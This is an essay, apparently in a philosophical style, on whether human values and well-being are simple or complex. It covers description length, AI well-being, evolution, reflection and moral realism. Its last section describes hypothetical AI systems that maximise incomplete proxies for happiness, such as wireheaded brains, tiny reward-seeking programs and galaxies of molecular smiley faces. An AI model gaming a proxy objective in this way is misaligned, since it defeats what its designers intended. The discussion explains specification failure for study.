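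Bostrom then considers a computer with unreliable parts that happens, by luck, to run the whole program correctly. If its parts work almost perfectly, it has the experience. If they produce random outputs that only happen to match the program, it doesn't. He finds it implausible that there is a sharp line in between, and suggests that such a machine could produce a fraction of a mind, such as 0.85. The formula would then need a weight qᵢ for each subject:

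V(w) = Σᵢ qᵢ ∫ hᵢ(t) dt.

If we say instead that there is no fact in such cases about whether the machine has the experience, then V has no definite value for a world that contains the machine.

### Adding up an infinite world

Duplication does not solve V's problem if the universe is infinite. Under Duplication, torture adds a pain, but if the world already contains infinitely many pains like it, one more does not change the total. If there are also infinitely many pleasures, the sum may not exist, just as 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … does not converge.

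When an act affects only finitely many lives, we can ignore the totals and add up the differences it makes. We need another method if its effects spread without end. One idea is to choose a starting point and average the well-being inside larger and larger regions around it. Suppose happy people at level 1 and unhappy people at level −1 alternate along an endless road. The average tends to 0. Now suppose they change places so that there are two happy people for every unhappy one along any long stretch. This leaves nobody out, because there are infinitely many of each. The average now tends to 1/3, even though nobody's life has become any better.

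A hedonist who thinks that where people stand can't matter in itself must reject this method, and no alternative is generally accepted. Whichever method she chooses becomes part of her rule for adding up well-being, so the rule can no longer be stated in one line.

### How long is a description of V?

Let R be the rule for adding up and S the criterion for finding and counting subjects. If we have programs for R, S and h, we can join them to make a program for V. So

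K(V) ≤ K(R) + K(S) + K(h) + c,

where c covers the instructions that join the parts, provided that the machine can tell where each program ends. The methods for comparing people and finding the zero point belong to h. Given S and h, all that remains is R, so V has a short description *relative to them*. This is the sense in which "value is total pleasure" is a simple theory. A desire theorist can use the same formula with a program for desires in place of h, and an objective-list theorist can use programs for friendship, knowledge and so on.

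This is only an upper bound, because V could have a shorter program that contains no separate programs for S and h. For example, if pleasure and pain always cancelled out by the end of a life, V would be 0 for every finite world in which people lived out their lives, and a program could return 0 without any theory of minds.

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article on a reference site that covers AI, mentions that a very simple computer, a Turing machine with perhaps 100 states, might identify what we value by repeatedly simulating the evolution of intelligent species until one turned out relatively similar to humanity. With two symbols, the machine's instructions would fit in about 220 bytes. But running it would take an absurd amount of computing power and might create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. Nobody would know which short program to run, either. So a short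 description of what we value might exist and still be useless for specifying it.

There is also a limit to how much simpler than h a program for V could be. Imagine a world with one subject, and a second world exactly like it except that it ends a second earlier. The difference in value between the two worlds is the pleasure in that last second. Anyone who had a program for V could therefore measure a subject's pleasure by running it on both worlds and subtracting, which takes only a few extra lines:

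K(h) ≤ K(V) + c′.

The argument assumes that V is correct even for odd worlds like these, and that a subject's pleasure at a time doesn't depend on anything outside the subject or on what happens later. A hedonist should accept both, and if she does, she can't claim that value is simple while admitting that measuring pleasure takes a very long program. In the imaginary case where pleasure and pain always cancelled, the program that returns 0 would fail this test because it would give the wrong value for a life that ended early.

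### A theory of minds that we need anyway

A hedonist might accept all this but deny that it makes her theory of *value* more complex. A machine that predicts what people do needs a detailed model of their minds whatever its objective is. If that model already contains a quantity that matches pleasure, a specification of value only has to point to it. Picking one quantity out of a billion takes about 30 bits.

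The description of V could be very long on its own but very short for a machine that already has the right model. But a pluralist can say the same about her theory. A good model of people also has to represent friendship, knowledge and freedom, so she could pick out ten goods in about 300 bits and then specify their weights. Once the machine has the model, hedonism is only slightly simpler than pluralism.

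A bigger problem with relying on a predictive model is that doubling Ben's scale, or counting two identical computers as one subject, doesn't change any prediction about behavior. A machine could therefore predict everybody perfectly without having a quantity in its model that settles which scale is right or how many subjects there are. The model may contain the physical facts that settle these questions, if there are any. But whoever writes the specification would still have to explain how to calculate the answers from those facts, which means writing the missing parts of S and h.

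### Is pleasure a natural kind?

Those parts might be short. Water's formula, H2O, has only three characters. Philosophers call a category like water a natural kind, because the things in it share an underlying nature that we can discover. If valence (how pleasant an experience is) is also a natural kind, scientists might find a short physical description of it.

Some evidence suggests that human pleasures share a mechanism. *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* (Crisp and Kringelbach, 2017) compares two hypotheses. The "bolt-on" view is that the brain makes eating, music and sport pleasant by adding activity in the same pleasure circuits to each experience. The "dissimilarity" view is that no circuit is common to all of them. Brain scans support the bolt-on view, showing that food, sex, drugs, friends, music and art produce strikingly similar activity in a network that includes parts of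 the prefrontal cortex and several deeper structures, such as the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum.

Crisp and Kringelbach add that evolution tends to reuse old circuits, and that a "common currency" in the brain would help people choose between, say, listening to an opera and looking after their children. They use these findings against Mill's claim that higher pleasures are a different kind of pleasure, but they concede that much of the evidence is still missing. They also allow that the combination of thought and pleasure might feel different from either alone, and scans can't currently show whether it does.

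Brain activity that accompanies pleasure may not produce it. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that stimulating small "hotspots" in the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum of rodents can increase or decrease their signs of liking a sweet taste. In humans, activity in a region of the cortex above the eyes seems to track how pleasant people find things. *Can they Feel?* identifies the ventral pallidum as the only hotspot where damage takes away normal sensory pleasure. This suggests that the part of the brain that generates pleasure is much smaller than the network that is active in scans, which is encouraging if we want a short description of pleasure.

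Even so, a description of this circuit might not describe *felt* pleasure. Berridge (2018) argues in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that people can have positive and negative reactions without feeling them. In one experiment he describes, thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. After the happy faces, they poured and drank more of a fruit drink than after neutral ones, and were willing to pay much more for it. After the angry faces, they poured and drank less and were willing to pay less. Their reported mood didn't change.

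These people may have had feelings too faint to report. But if Berridge is right that the reactions were unconscious, activity of the right kind isn't enough for pleasure in the hedonist's sense, and h must also test for consciousness. It must also separate pleasure from "wanting" a reward, which Berridge distinguishes from "liking" it. Wanting depends on a different brain system and can become excessive in addiction, so a program that counted it as pleasure would assign a high value to an addict's cravings.

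A description of the circuit would also cover only brains like ours. If pleasure just is activity in certain mammalian cells, no computer could feel it. If pleasure is whatever plays the role those cells play in us, a computer might feel it, but somebody has to describe that role in general terms. The scans don't show which definition is right.

Michael Johnson made a more ambitious proposal in *Principia Qualia* (2016). He assumes that for every experience there is a mathematical object that represents exactly what it is like, and conjectures that the more symmetrical this object is, the more pleasant the experience. If he is right, h could have a very short description that applied to both brains and computers. But the program would first have to turn a physical system into the right mathematical object, and nobody knows how to do this. Johnson also hasn't precisely defined the symmetry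 he means, though he expects the right definition to be obvious once there is a full theory of consciousness.

Johnson's colleagues suggested a rough test in which they would measure how harmonious the patterns of activity in a person's brain are and check whether the result matches how good the person feels. They planned to begin testing in 2021. Critics who had asked them for evidence said they had received none. *A review of Principia Qualia* argues that such correlations would tell us little without a wider theory of consciousness. That may be too pessimistic, since a reliable correlation would give us a useful measure for people, though it would not show that the same measure worked for a computer. So far, the conjecture has much less evidence behind it than the work on pleasure circuits.

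### Pointing at examples

Perhaps we don't need a definition. We can give a machine examples, such as a hot bath, a good joke and a toothache, and tell it to find whatever makes the first two pleasant and the third painful.

This works if one category fits the examples much better than any other. In a scenario from the Arbital article, programmers try to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI that keeps finding categories they did not intend. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After the programmers give it more examples, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a simulated world. A hedonist can't object in principle to the wire or the simulation, which are versions of the experience machine. But she needs to know whether the tiny programs feel anything, because on her view a universe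 full of programs that feel nothing is worthless.

More examples would help only if they were of the right kind. Twenty yes-or-no examples can distinguish at most about a million possible definitions, and a thousand can distinguish vastly more. But every example we can label with confidence involves a human or an animal fairly like one. Two definitions could give the same answers for all of these examples and different answers for the learning programs. To choose between those definitions by example, we would already need to know whether the programs were happy.

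### Do any AI systems have well-being?

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing machines may be subjects. They discuss language agents, which consist of a large language model, a program trained to produce text, inside a larger program that stores observations, goals and plans. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do, and included their suggestions in its plans.

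Whether this made the agent any better off depends on what well-being is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go through the main theories and find that the answer for the same system varies with the theory.

| Theory of well-being | What the agent would need | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism, if pleasure is a felt quality | Experiences with that quality | Probably no well-being |
| Hedonism, if pleasure depends on attitudes | Attitudes to its own states, or a record of how well its desires are being satisfied | Perhaps, or after a small change in design |
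| Desire theory | Desires that it can satisfy | Yes |
| Objective-list theory | Goods such as knowledge and achievement | Yes |

They think the agent has desires because it meets the requirements of most theories of desire. It stores a sentence that describes its goal, and that sentence causes it to act in ways that tend to bring about the party. The first two rows differ because of the disagreement about what pleasures have in common. So two people who both believe value is total pleasure could still disagree about whether a town full of these agents adds anything to V.

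Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the common view that nothing can be good or bad for a thing that isn't conscious. They imagine a being that behaves just like a person but has no experiences, and then give it one unchanging experience of a plain white field. If satisfying its desires did it no good before, they say, adding the white field shouldn't make any difference. This is a good argument against the view that *any* consciousness is enough to turn satisfied desires into well-being. It doesn't refute the view that a desire counts only if the subject feels the attraction of what it wants, because the white field has nothing to do with the being's desires.

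Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that most philosophers don't think desire requires consciousness. But a philosopher can agree and still hold that only felt desires matter to well-being. Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and holds that only genuine attraction counts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might be genuinely attracted to whatever it comes to want by reasoning from its basic goals, but such reasoning isn't enough if genuine attraction has to be felt.

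Veit's *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* concludes that they have not shown that AI agents can have welfare without consciousness. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) goes further, arguing that the leading versions of all three theories do not imply that current AI systems have well-being. Other critics doubt that language agents have the relevant sort of beliefs and desires.

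If desires are enough for well-being, a company such as Microsoft might have it too. To avoid this, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that something has no desires if what it does always depends on someone else's thoughts about what it will do. This rules out a puppet, however lifelike, because its behaviour depends on the puppeteer's thoughts. It also rules out Microsoft. When Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and she does so because of her beliefs about what Microsoft is doing. The condition seems reasonable, but it must be worded so that it doesn't exclude a soldier on parade whose sergeant planned his every movement. Each added clause makes the criterion for identifying subjects of well-being longer.

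The stakes could be large because agents are easy to copy. If each had only a hundredth as much well-being as a person, a trillion of them would still have more in total than eight billion people. If they have none, using resources for their sake would be a waste.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't claim to be certain that AI systems have well-being, but they consider it reasonable to be at least 10 per cent confident that some do. To show why that matters, they imagine a video of someone in a room, and a button that pays you ten dollars and tortures the person in the video. Even if you think there is a 90 per cent chance that the "person" is only a robotic dummy, it would clearly be wrong to press the button. The example is convincing because you would give up only ten dollars by not pressing it. When caution requires a greater sacrifice, we also need to know how much well-being is at stake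 and how likely it is that there is any. A specification could multiply each possible subject's well-being by the probability that it is a subject, but whoever writes it would then have to supply those probabilities too.

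## Is there reason to expect human values to be simple or complex?

Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest description of human values, so people argue from how our values came about, or from what they would become if we thought about them long enough. Most of these arguments are about what people value, which could be complex even if what is good is simple.

### Evolution's one criterion and our many desires

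In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky explains why humans ended up with many aims even though natural selection, which shaped our minds, has a single, simple criterion. A gene spreads if it leads to more copies of itself, including copies in the bodies of relatives. Biologists call success by this measure inclusive genetic fitness.

We clearly don't value fitness for its own sake. People use contraception without feeling that they have missed the point of sex. *humans aren't fitness maximizers* describes an offer in which you die now and something made from your atoms does whatever will best spread your genes. If we valued only fitness, this would be about the best offer anyone could make us, but hardly anyone would accept it.

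An animal could in principle care only about fitness. It would not need an appetite, because it would know that starving animals don't reproduce, and it would give up sweets as soon as they harmed its chances of reproducing. But it would need to know a great deal about what leads to reproduction, which biologists have only worked out in the last century or so. Our early mammal ancestors also couldn't reason far enough ahead to see that fat eaten in autumn would help them survive the winter and breed in spring. Selection favoured brains that made fatty food rewarding, so the animals only had to work out how to find more of it. Over time, animals also came to find it rewarding to mate, help their siblings, form alliances and discover things.

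When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what their brains already found rewarding. This required a much smaller change to the brain than replacing every reward with the single aim of reproducing and the facts needed to achieve it. As a result, humans have what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire" instead of one goal.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a similar account with more of the biology. He borrows the term "vicarious selector" from Donald T. Campbell for a mechanism that rules out a bad action before it can kill the animal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Selectors that evolved later tend to steer us away from danger earlier. Pain makes us pull back from thorns, but once we can imagine the pain, we walk around the bush. Heylighen argues that we have a great many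 of these mechanisms, from taste receptors to social norms, and that nothing in us combines their outputs into one overall score.

This explains well why people want many different things. But as with Frankena's list, the length of a description depends less on the number of items than on what each one covers. People find some puzzles interesting and others boring, for instance, so a description of human curiosity would have to specify which ones interest them.

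The desires also have to be weighed against one another. Heylighen imagines someone judging a purchase by 24 criteria, such as price, safety and elegance. Even if she could measure all of them, she would need 24 weights. If each pair of criteria could also interact, she would need another 276 numbers.

Heylighen concludes that nobody could specify a complete formula for scoring outcomes, because no physical computer could evaluate all the combinations of variables that matter. But this is a problem about computing power, and a formula can be short even if nobody can apply it. For example, a short program could in principle find the best move in any chess position by trying every continuation, but no computer could finish running it.

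### Most possible values are complex

Another argument for complexity ignores history and relies on the fact that almost all long strings are incompressible. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different strings of 1,000 bytes, but fewer than 2⁷⁹²¹ descriptions of 990 bytes or less, so the share of these strings that can be shortened by even ten bytes is less than

2⁷⁹²¹ / 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁷⁹,

or about one in 600 billion trillion. If we think of every possible set of values as a long string, almost all of them are complex.

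A commenter on LessWrong used this idea to argue that we should assume human values are complex until we have strong evidence that they are simple. He compared expecting simple values to expecting the air molecules in a room to stay in one corner, arranged in a regular grid.

But the forces between atoms do sometimes arrange them in a regular grid, as in every grain of salt. We can rely on the count only if every string is equally likely, and nobody thinks our values came about that way. Another commenter pointed out that much of mathematics tends to be simple, so we need a reason to think minds are different.

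Evolution gives us a reason to expect human values to be complex. Natural selection is not random, but it can only modify what already exists, so it preserves many accidents. Yudkowsky mentions the human retina, which is built backwards, with its wiring in front of the cells that detect light. If our desires have a similar history, they probably include many details that no short rule would predict.

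Human values are still very unlike random strings of unlimited length. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, so it would fit in 750 megabytes, and it also has to specify the rest of the body. This puts an upper limit on the inborn part of our values, though a loose one, because a genome does nothing without a cell to read it. The limit also doesn't cover what we learn. The counting argument shows that we shouldn't treat simplicity as the default, but almost all the evidence that our values are complex comes from their history.

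### Why goodness may feel simple anyway

Our values could be complex even though goodness doesn't *feel* complicated. The brain may do a long calculation that we are not aware of and give us only the result. Similarly, native English speakers hear at once that "the big red bus" is right and "the red big bus" is wrong. The error seems to be in the phrase itself, and few speakers could state the rule.

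Similarly, most people immediately reject the tiny learning programs in the Arbital scenario as a poor kind of happiness. They may therefore expect a machine to learn this judgment as easily as it learns to tell red from blue, even if the judgment depends on many things.

This fits Yudkowsky's explanation of why Moore's questions stay open, according to which "good" is our label for an overall verdict. That explanation gives us a reason to distrust the feeling that goodness is simple, but no reason to think that goodness is complex, since we can also see at a glance which of two sticks is longer, and length is simple.

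### What would survive reflection?

In 2011 the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that the evolutionary argument explains our drives, which may not be our values. Nobody would describe a person's values by including the swearing caused by her Tourette's syndrome, or exactly how easily some people become addicted to gambling. Our real values might be the ones we would hold in reflective equilibrium, the state in which our principles and particular judgements agree after full reflection. In that case, we might discard most of our drives as mere behaviour, and what remained could be simple.

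One reader asked Dai whether he would discard boredom, which stops us from wanting the same pleasant experience forever. Dai thought he might. He got bored, but he sometimes wished he didn't, and he saw no clear reason to turn the emotion into a preference. He disliked the idea of a future in which everyone enjoyed the same thing over and over, but this seemed to be because it looked too easy. He suspected that he only minded this because he wanted to show other people that he liked a challenge.

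Dai thought of reflection as deciding which feelings to turn into preferences, so each feeling needs a reason to be included. Someone who believes in complex value would say that we keep what we care about unless we find a reason to give it up. For many of our desires, we may never find a decisive reason either way, and Dai's rule would remove all of these while the other rule would keep them. Dai didn't show that his rule was correct, and a strict version of it might remove pleasure too.

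Another commenter replied that some values are self-protecting. A mother deciding whether to stop caring about her daughter still cares about her, so she has a strong reason to refuse. The desire for varied experiences may be self-protecting in a similar way. Someone objected that beliefs can be self-protecting too, and that this is no reason to hold them. A man who believes that doubt is a sin, for example, will avoid examining that belief. The comparison is fair if there are facts about value that the mother could be getting wrong. Otherwise, she can judge her love only by the other things she cares about, and it's hard to see why she should give it up.

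We can say something general about how reflection affects description length. Suppose that P is a procedure for reflecting, H is the person who starts it, and E is everything she reads and experiences along the way. If these determine the values V that she ends up with, then

K(V) ≤ K(P) + K(H) + K(E) + c.

Her final values can't be much more complex than the things that produced them, but they could be far simpler, just as a long calculation can end in a single digit. So nothing about reflection itself rules out Dai's suggestion. He concluded only that the evolutionary argument doesn't justify telling everyone who claims to have simple values that they are mistaken. He did not claim to have shown that human values are simple.

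### Would reflection end in one place?

Dai's suggestion assumes that there is an answer to what a person would value after full reflection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is always a single answer. Suppose you think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that a certain novel, which contains no false statements or errors of logic, would turn you into an egoist. Whether your real values are selfish then depends on whether your ideal self has read it. You could call the novel's effect brainwashing or insight, and after reading it you would call it insight.

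Giving the ideal self all the information there is might not avoid the problem, because the order in which she learned things might affect what she ended up valuing. She would also be so unlike you that you might not trust her. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate machines for a purpose no human could understand. Asked whether the machines are conscious, this other self says the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, and he isn't sure he should defer to his other self.

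The person's own views about how to reflect don't settle which procedure to use either, because she may be torn between several. If we ask which one she would choose after ideal reflection, we first have to say what ideal reflection is. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to vote using the best one.

He allows that the possible outcomes might converge, or at least overlap a good deal. None of his plausible ideal selves, for instance, would spend their resources on eating bricks. But if the outcomes do not converge, the same person could arrive at hedonism by one path and at a long list of goods by another, and there would be no fact about whether her real values were simple. A reader of Dai's post made a similar point about people who rewrite their own minds. If one starts by protecting her values against simplification and another by weakening that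 protection, they will probably end up with very different values.

Complex values could also have simple results. In an earlier post, *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), Dai pointed out that many of our desires are easy to satisfy once we have enough resources, while a few might always leave us wanting more. Suppose that friendship, beauty and everything else except pleasure can never add more than 100 units of value in total, while each unit of resources spent on pleasure adds a hundredth of a unit. With 1,000 units of resources, pleasure can add at most 10 units of value, so the other goods matter much more. With a billion, pleasure can add ten million, and the other goods together add at most a hundred-thousandth as much.

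Someone with these values could get nearly everything she wanted from a specification that mentioned only pleasure. As Dai noted, this works only if the values are additive. If pleasure is worth little without friendship or variety, leaving out these smaller terms could lose most of the total value, which is the thesis that value is fragile.

### Moral realism and simple value

A comment by the philosopher Toby Ord on Dai's 2010 post helps explain why people disagree so sharply about whether value is simple or complex. Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants, and anti-realists deny this. Ord noticed that many LessWrong writers combined anti-realism with a belief in complex value, and he thought the two go well together. If value depends on what human beings are like, it can be complex because we are. Realism goes well with simple value,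 because if goodness is a basic feature of reality, a law of value with a thousand clauses seems as unlikely as a physics with a thousand fundamental forces.

Human values could be simple or complex whether or not moral realism is true. An anti-realist might want only one thing, while Moore and Ross were realists who believed in several goods. Boyd, also a realist, identified goodness with a cluster of things that satisfy human needs.

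Ord mentioned the pairing because he thought people on LessWrong were far too confident in rejecting moral realism. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 56.3 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 27.7 per cent anti-realism. He thought even experts couldn't reasonably be more than 70 per cent confident of either view, while people on LessWrong often sounded 98 per cent sure of anti-realism.

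Another commenter found that realism's lead was much smaller among philosophers who specialised in meta-ethics, the field that studies this question, at 42.5 per cent to 38.2. He also noticed that 87 per cent of philosophers of religion were realists, and suspected that much of the support for realism came from people who believed in God.

The later survey, Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, counts against the suspicion that belief in God explains most of the support for moral realism. It collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. Carini's *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality* reports that 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards realism and 26 per cent anti-realism. Among atheists, 59 per cent were realists.

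Support for realism is only indirect support for simple value, because many realists are pluralists. If you think realism has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that value has a 40 per cent chance of being simple if realism is true but only a 5 per cent chance if it is false, then you should give simple value a 22.5 per cent chance overall. With those numbers, it would be reasonable to bet on complexity, but not to ignore the possibility that value is simple.

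### Does Occam's razor apply to ethics?

The link between realism and simple value relies on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest of the theories that explain the evidence equally well. This is a principle about what to believe. A map-maker who applies it to the coast of Norway won't add fjords without evidence, but it gives her no reason to straighten the ones that are there. The coast has a very long description, even though the forces that shaped it may follow short laws.

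What people happen to want is more like the shape of a coastline than like the laws of physics. A psychologist studying Anna's desires shouldn't invent any that she doesn't have. But if the evidence shows that Anna wants forty different things for their own sake, the psychologist has no reason to expect thirty-nine of them to be illusions. And if Anna decided to want only one of them because that would be simpler, she wouldn't be correcting a mistake.

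If there are facts about value that don't depend on us, the razor has a clearer role, since we can ask which theory of those facts best explains our evidence. But Hurka denies that even this gives us a reason to favour simple theories over compelling judgements. He observes that philosophers in the late twentieth century tended to prefer theories with only a few modest goods, and he finds no persuasive reason for the preference. He thinks we should unify goods where we can, but not by ignoring those that seem compelling.

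He gives an example of how to unify two goods, knowledge and achievement, without losing either. Knowledge means having beliefs that match the world, and achievement means making the world match one's aim. Both seem more valuable when they bring many smaller things together, as when a law of physics explains many events or a long project organises many tasks. A theory that uses this shared structure can be shorter than one that describes the two goods separately.

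Carlsmith notes that scientists may be right to value simplicity because the truth in their fields is often simple. But if there are no independent facts about value, we can't justify favoring simplicity when we reflect on our values by saying that it leads to the truth.

Simplicity might still reduce the effect of our mistakes. If some of our moral judgements are wrong, a theory with a separate clause for each judgement will copy all the errors. A simpler theory may smooth them out, as a straight line through scattered measurements can be more accurate than a curve through every point. This is a good reason to distrust a theory that needs a new clause for every case, but it doesn't tell us how simple the right theory is. A straight line is only an improvement if the true relationship is nearly straight. Scientists can check that by taking new measurements, but in ethics we can only consult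 more of the same judgements.

### The epistemic argument for hedonism

Some hedonists argue for simple value without relying on a taste for simple theories. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, accepts that hedonism conflicts with many of our moral intuitions, but he thinks we shouldn't trust those intuitions. His argument begins by threatening all our moral beliefs:

1. When two people disagree about morality, at least one of them is wrong.
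2. People disagree about morality a great deal, so there is a great deal of moral error.
3. If there is widespread error about a subject, we should keep only the beliefs about it that come from a reliable process.
4. If there is widespread error about morality, no process for forming moral beliefs is reliable.
5. So we should give up all our moral beliefs.

To show how deep the disagreement goes, Sinhababu describes a scene near the end of the *Odyssey*. Telemachus hangs twelve servant women because they were insolent and slept with his mother's suitors. In the poem this is part of a happy ending, and nobody thinks of avenging the women. People also disagree about facts, but Sinhababu thinks their factual beliefs often come from their moral views. Someone who already believes that men should rule women, for instance, will readily believe that women are less rational.

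Sinhababu argues that other people's moral beliefs are full of errors, so yours probably are too. He compares dismissing their errors as irrelevant to you to doubting that you have an appendix because you have never seen it, even though doctors have found appendixes in other people.

He then rejects the fourth premise because he thinks one process, phenomenal introspection, is reliable. This means attending to an experience to find out what it is like. When we look at a lemon, we can tell that our experience of yellow is bright. Sinhababu thinks we can tell that an experience of pleasure is good in the same way. He argues that other people's pleasures must be good too, because an experience exactly like ours would have the same intrinsic properties. He concludes that we should believe in the goodness of pleasure and whatever follows from it, and suspend judgement about everything else.

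The argument also answers a challenge from evolution. Street and Richard Joyce have argued that selection shaped our moral beliefs because of how they affected reproduction, so it would be a coincidence if the beliefs matched any independent moral facts. A parent's belief that she ought to look after her children, for example, would have spread whether or not it was true. Sinhababu replies that selection made introspection reliable, because animals that often misjudged their own experiences would have formed bad beliefs about their surroundings and died. If the belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of introspection, it survives the challenge even if our other moral beliefs don't.

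Introspection may well be reliable about how experiences feel, but that doesn't make it reliable about what is good. An animal that mistook dark for bright might fall off a cliff, so natural selection would favor animals that didn't make that mistake. But an animal would behave the same way if pleasure merely felt good and had no value, so selection couldn't correct a mistaken belief that pleasure is good. Sinhababu can reply that goodness is part of how pleasure feels, just as brightness is part of how yellow looks. But the argument then depends on that claim, and evolution gives the claim no extra support.

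Carlsmith makes a similar objection in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*. He is willing to grant that we know our own pleasure directly and that it has a distinctive feel. But if goodness is something over and above the natural world, knowing pleasure directly doesn't give us knowledge of goodness, because pleasure is part of the natural world. If goodness is instead a natural property, we have to find out which one by working out how the word "good" picks out what it refers to and then checking what that is. Knowing exactly what pleasure feels like does neither.

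Sinhababu anticipates this second difficulty. He thinks we may discover that goodness is pleasure, as chemists discovered that water is H2O, and he connects the two with a theory of the concept of goodness. According to this theory, good states of affairs are the ones that hope and delight represent accurately, much as seeing the sky as blue can represent it accurately. But people feel hope and delight about many things besides pleasure, such as a friend's recovery or the proof of a theorem. The rest of Sinhababu's argument has to discredit hope and delight about these other things before he can conclude that the feelings are accurate only about pleasure.

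Even then, we would only have lost our evidence for other goods. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu says that we should doubt them, not reject them. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* draws a stronger conclusion from the same reasoning, that pleasure is *probably* the only good thing. To get from doubt to "probably", we need a further premise, such as Occam's razor, against believing in goods for which we have no reliable evidence. But if our moral judgements are as bad as Sinhababu thinks, our failure to detect other goods reliably is roughly what we should expect whether or not they exist.

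## What goes wrong when an incomplete definition of well-being is maximised?

Someone who has to write an objective for a powerful machine before philosophers agree on what is good might use the best definition of well-being she has, even though it leaves something out. Several writers have argued that even a small omission could ruin the result if the machine searches for whatever scores highest on that definition. Such a search depends much more on the definition being complete than most everyday decisions do. A teacher's rough idea of how her pupils are doing, for example, is usually good enough for deciding whom to help.

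### Writing "happiness" in code

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness. She needs a utility function, a rule that gives each possible world a number, and she wants that number to be proportional to the happiness in that world. The machine then looks for the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible results, weighted by their likelihood.

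No programming language has a built-in command for happiness. Defining it as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature" doesn't help, because no language has commands for enjoyment or human nature either. Bostrom points out that the definition must ultimately be written in terms the language contains, such as mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. He thinks a programmer would have the same problem defining justice or freedom.

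A programmer who can't write a complete definition of well-being will probably settle for a proxy, such as a satisfaction score. A proxy can be right about almost everything and still fail when a machine maximises it. For example, a formula might correctly score 999,999 out of a million possible worlds on a scale from 0 to 100, but give the last one, which is worthless, a score of 1,000. The formula would almost never be wrong about a world picked at random, but a machine that maximised it and could bring about any of the million would choose the worthless one.

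### Repairing the definition

In Arbital's scenario, each time the programmers correct the AI's idea of "worthwhile happiness", the new definition still allows an outcome they don't want. If they ask for something more like human happiness, that rules out tiny learning programs, but not a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. Asking for a fuller life rules out the wire but still allows a simulated world.

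So the programmers add to the definition that a person's beliefs should be true and her friends should be real people. The definition still doesn't tell the AI what makes a human relationship a good one to be happy about.

No new requirement follows from the earlier ones. By adding them, the programmers also take sides in the dispute about what well-being is. They partly answer which things are subjects when they require a human brain, and they reject every mental-state theory when they reject the simulated world. A hedonist would have stopped adding requirements much earlier, so the number of repairs depends partly on which theory of well-being is true.

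The Arbital article calls this story a very bad example that may still provide an important intuition. The warning is fair, since the author invented every failure. The AI in the story also describes each plan and waits for an answer, which a machine maximising its first definition would do only if someone had designed it to.

### Hibbard's smiling faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines should learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then use what these machines had learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy. In emails in May 2003, Yudkowsky objected that a machine could satisfy this objective with "euphoride", an imaginary drug, or with quintillions of tiny mannequins. The machine would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to replace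 people with the mannequins. He later asked whether such a machine would cover the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of making contradictory assumptions by imagining a machine that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley face from a human face.

In an email of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them the way somebody wants. The machine would easily tell a smiley face from a human face, but it might still put both in the category it had learned to value, because nothing in the pictures determines which category they belong to.

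Labelling some pictures leaves open how to sort the rest. Three pixels, each black or white, can form eight pictures, and there are 256 ways to sort those pictures into smiles and non-smiles. If a teacher labels five of them, there are still eight ways to sort the other three that fit her labels. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Magical Categories* about black-and-white pictures that are 256 pixels on each side. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ of those, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to *that* number. How a machine sorts the unlabelled pictures depends on how it generalises from the labelled ones.

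Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about army researchers who trained a program to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The program passed their tests but failed the Pentagon's, because all the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and it had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admits that he never found the original source, and in other versions the tanks were photographed in sunshine. Both are reasons not to treat the story as evidence, though the underlying point doesn't depend on it.

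Hibbard replied three days later that people largely agree on how to classify things, and that this is how they know what others mean. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with this consensus would learn it. Almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face isn't a human being. He had also given up on fixing the machine's concept of happiness in advance, and now wanted the machine to keep learning.

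Hibbard seems to be right that a very intelligent machine could learn what people mean by "smile". But smiles are only a proxy for happiness. Yudkowsky points out that a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile could still fix people's faces in permanent smiles and make copies of them. In 2004 Hibbard had suggested that expressions of human agreement should reinforce the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky thought such a machine would mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!"

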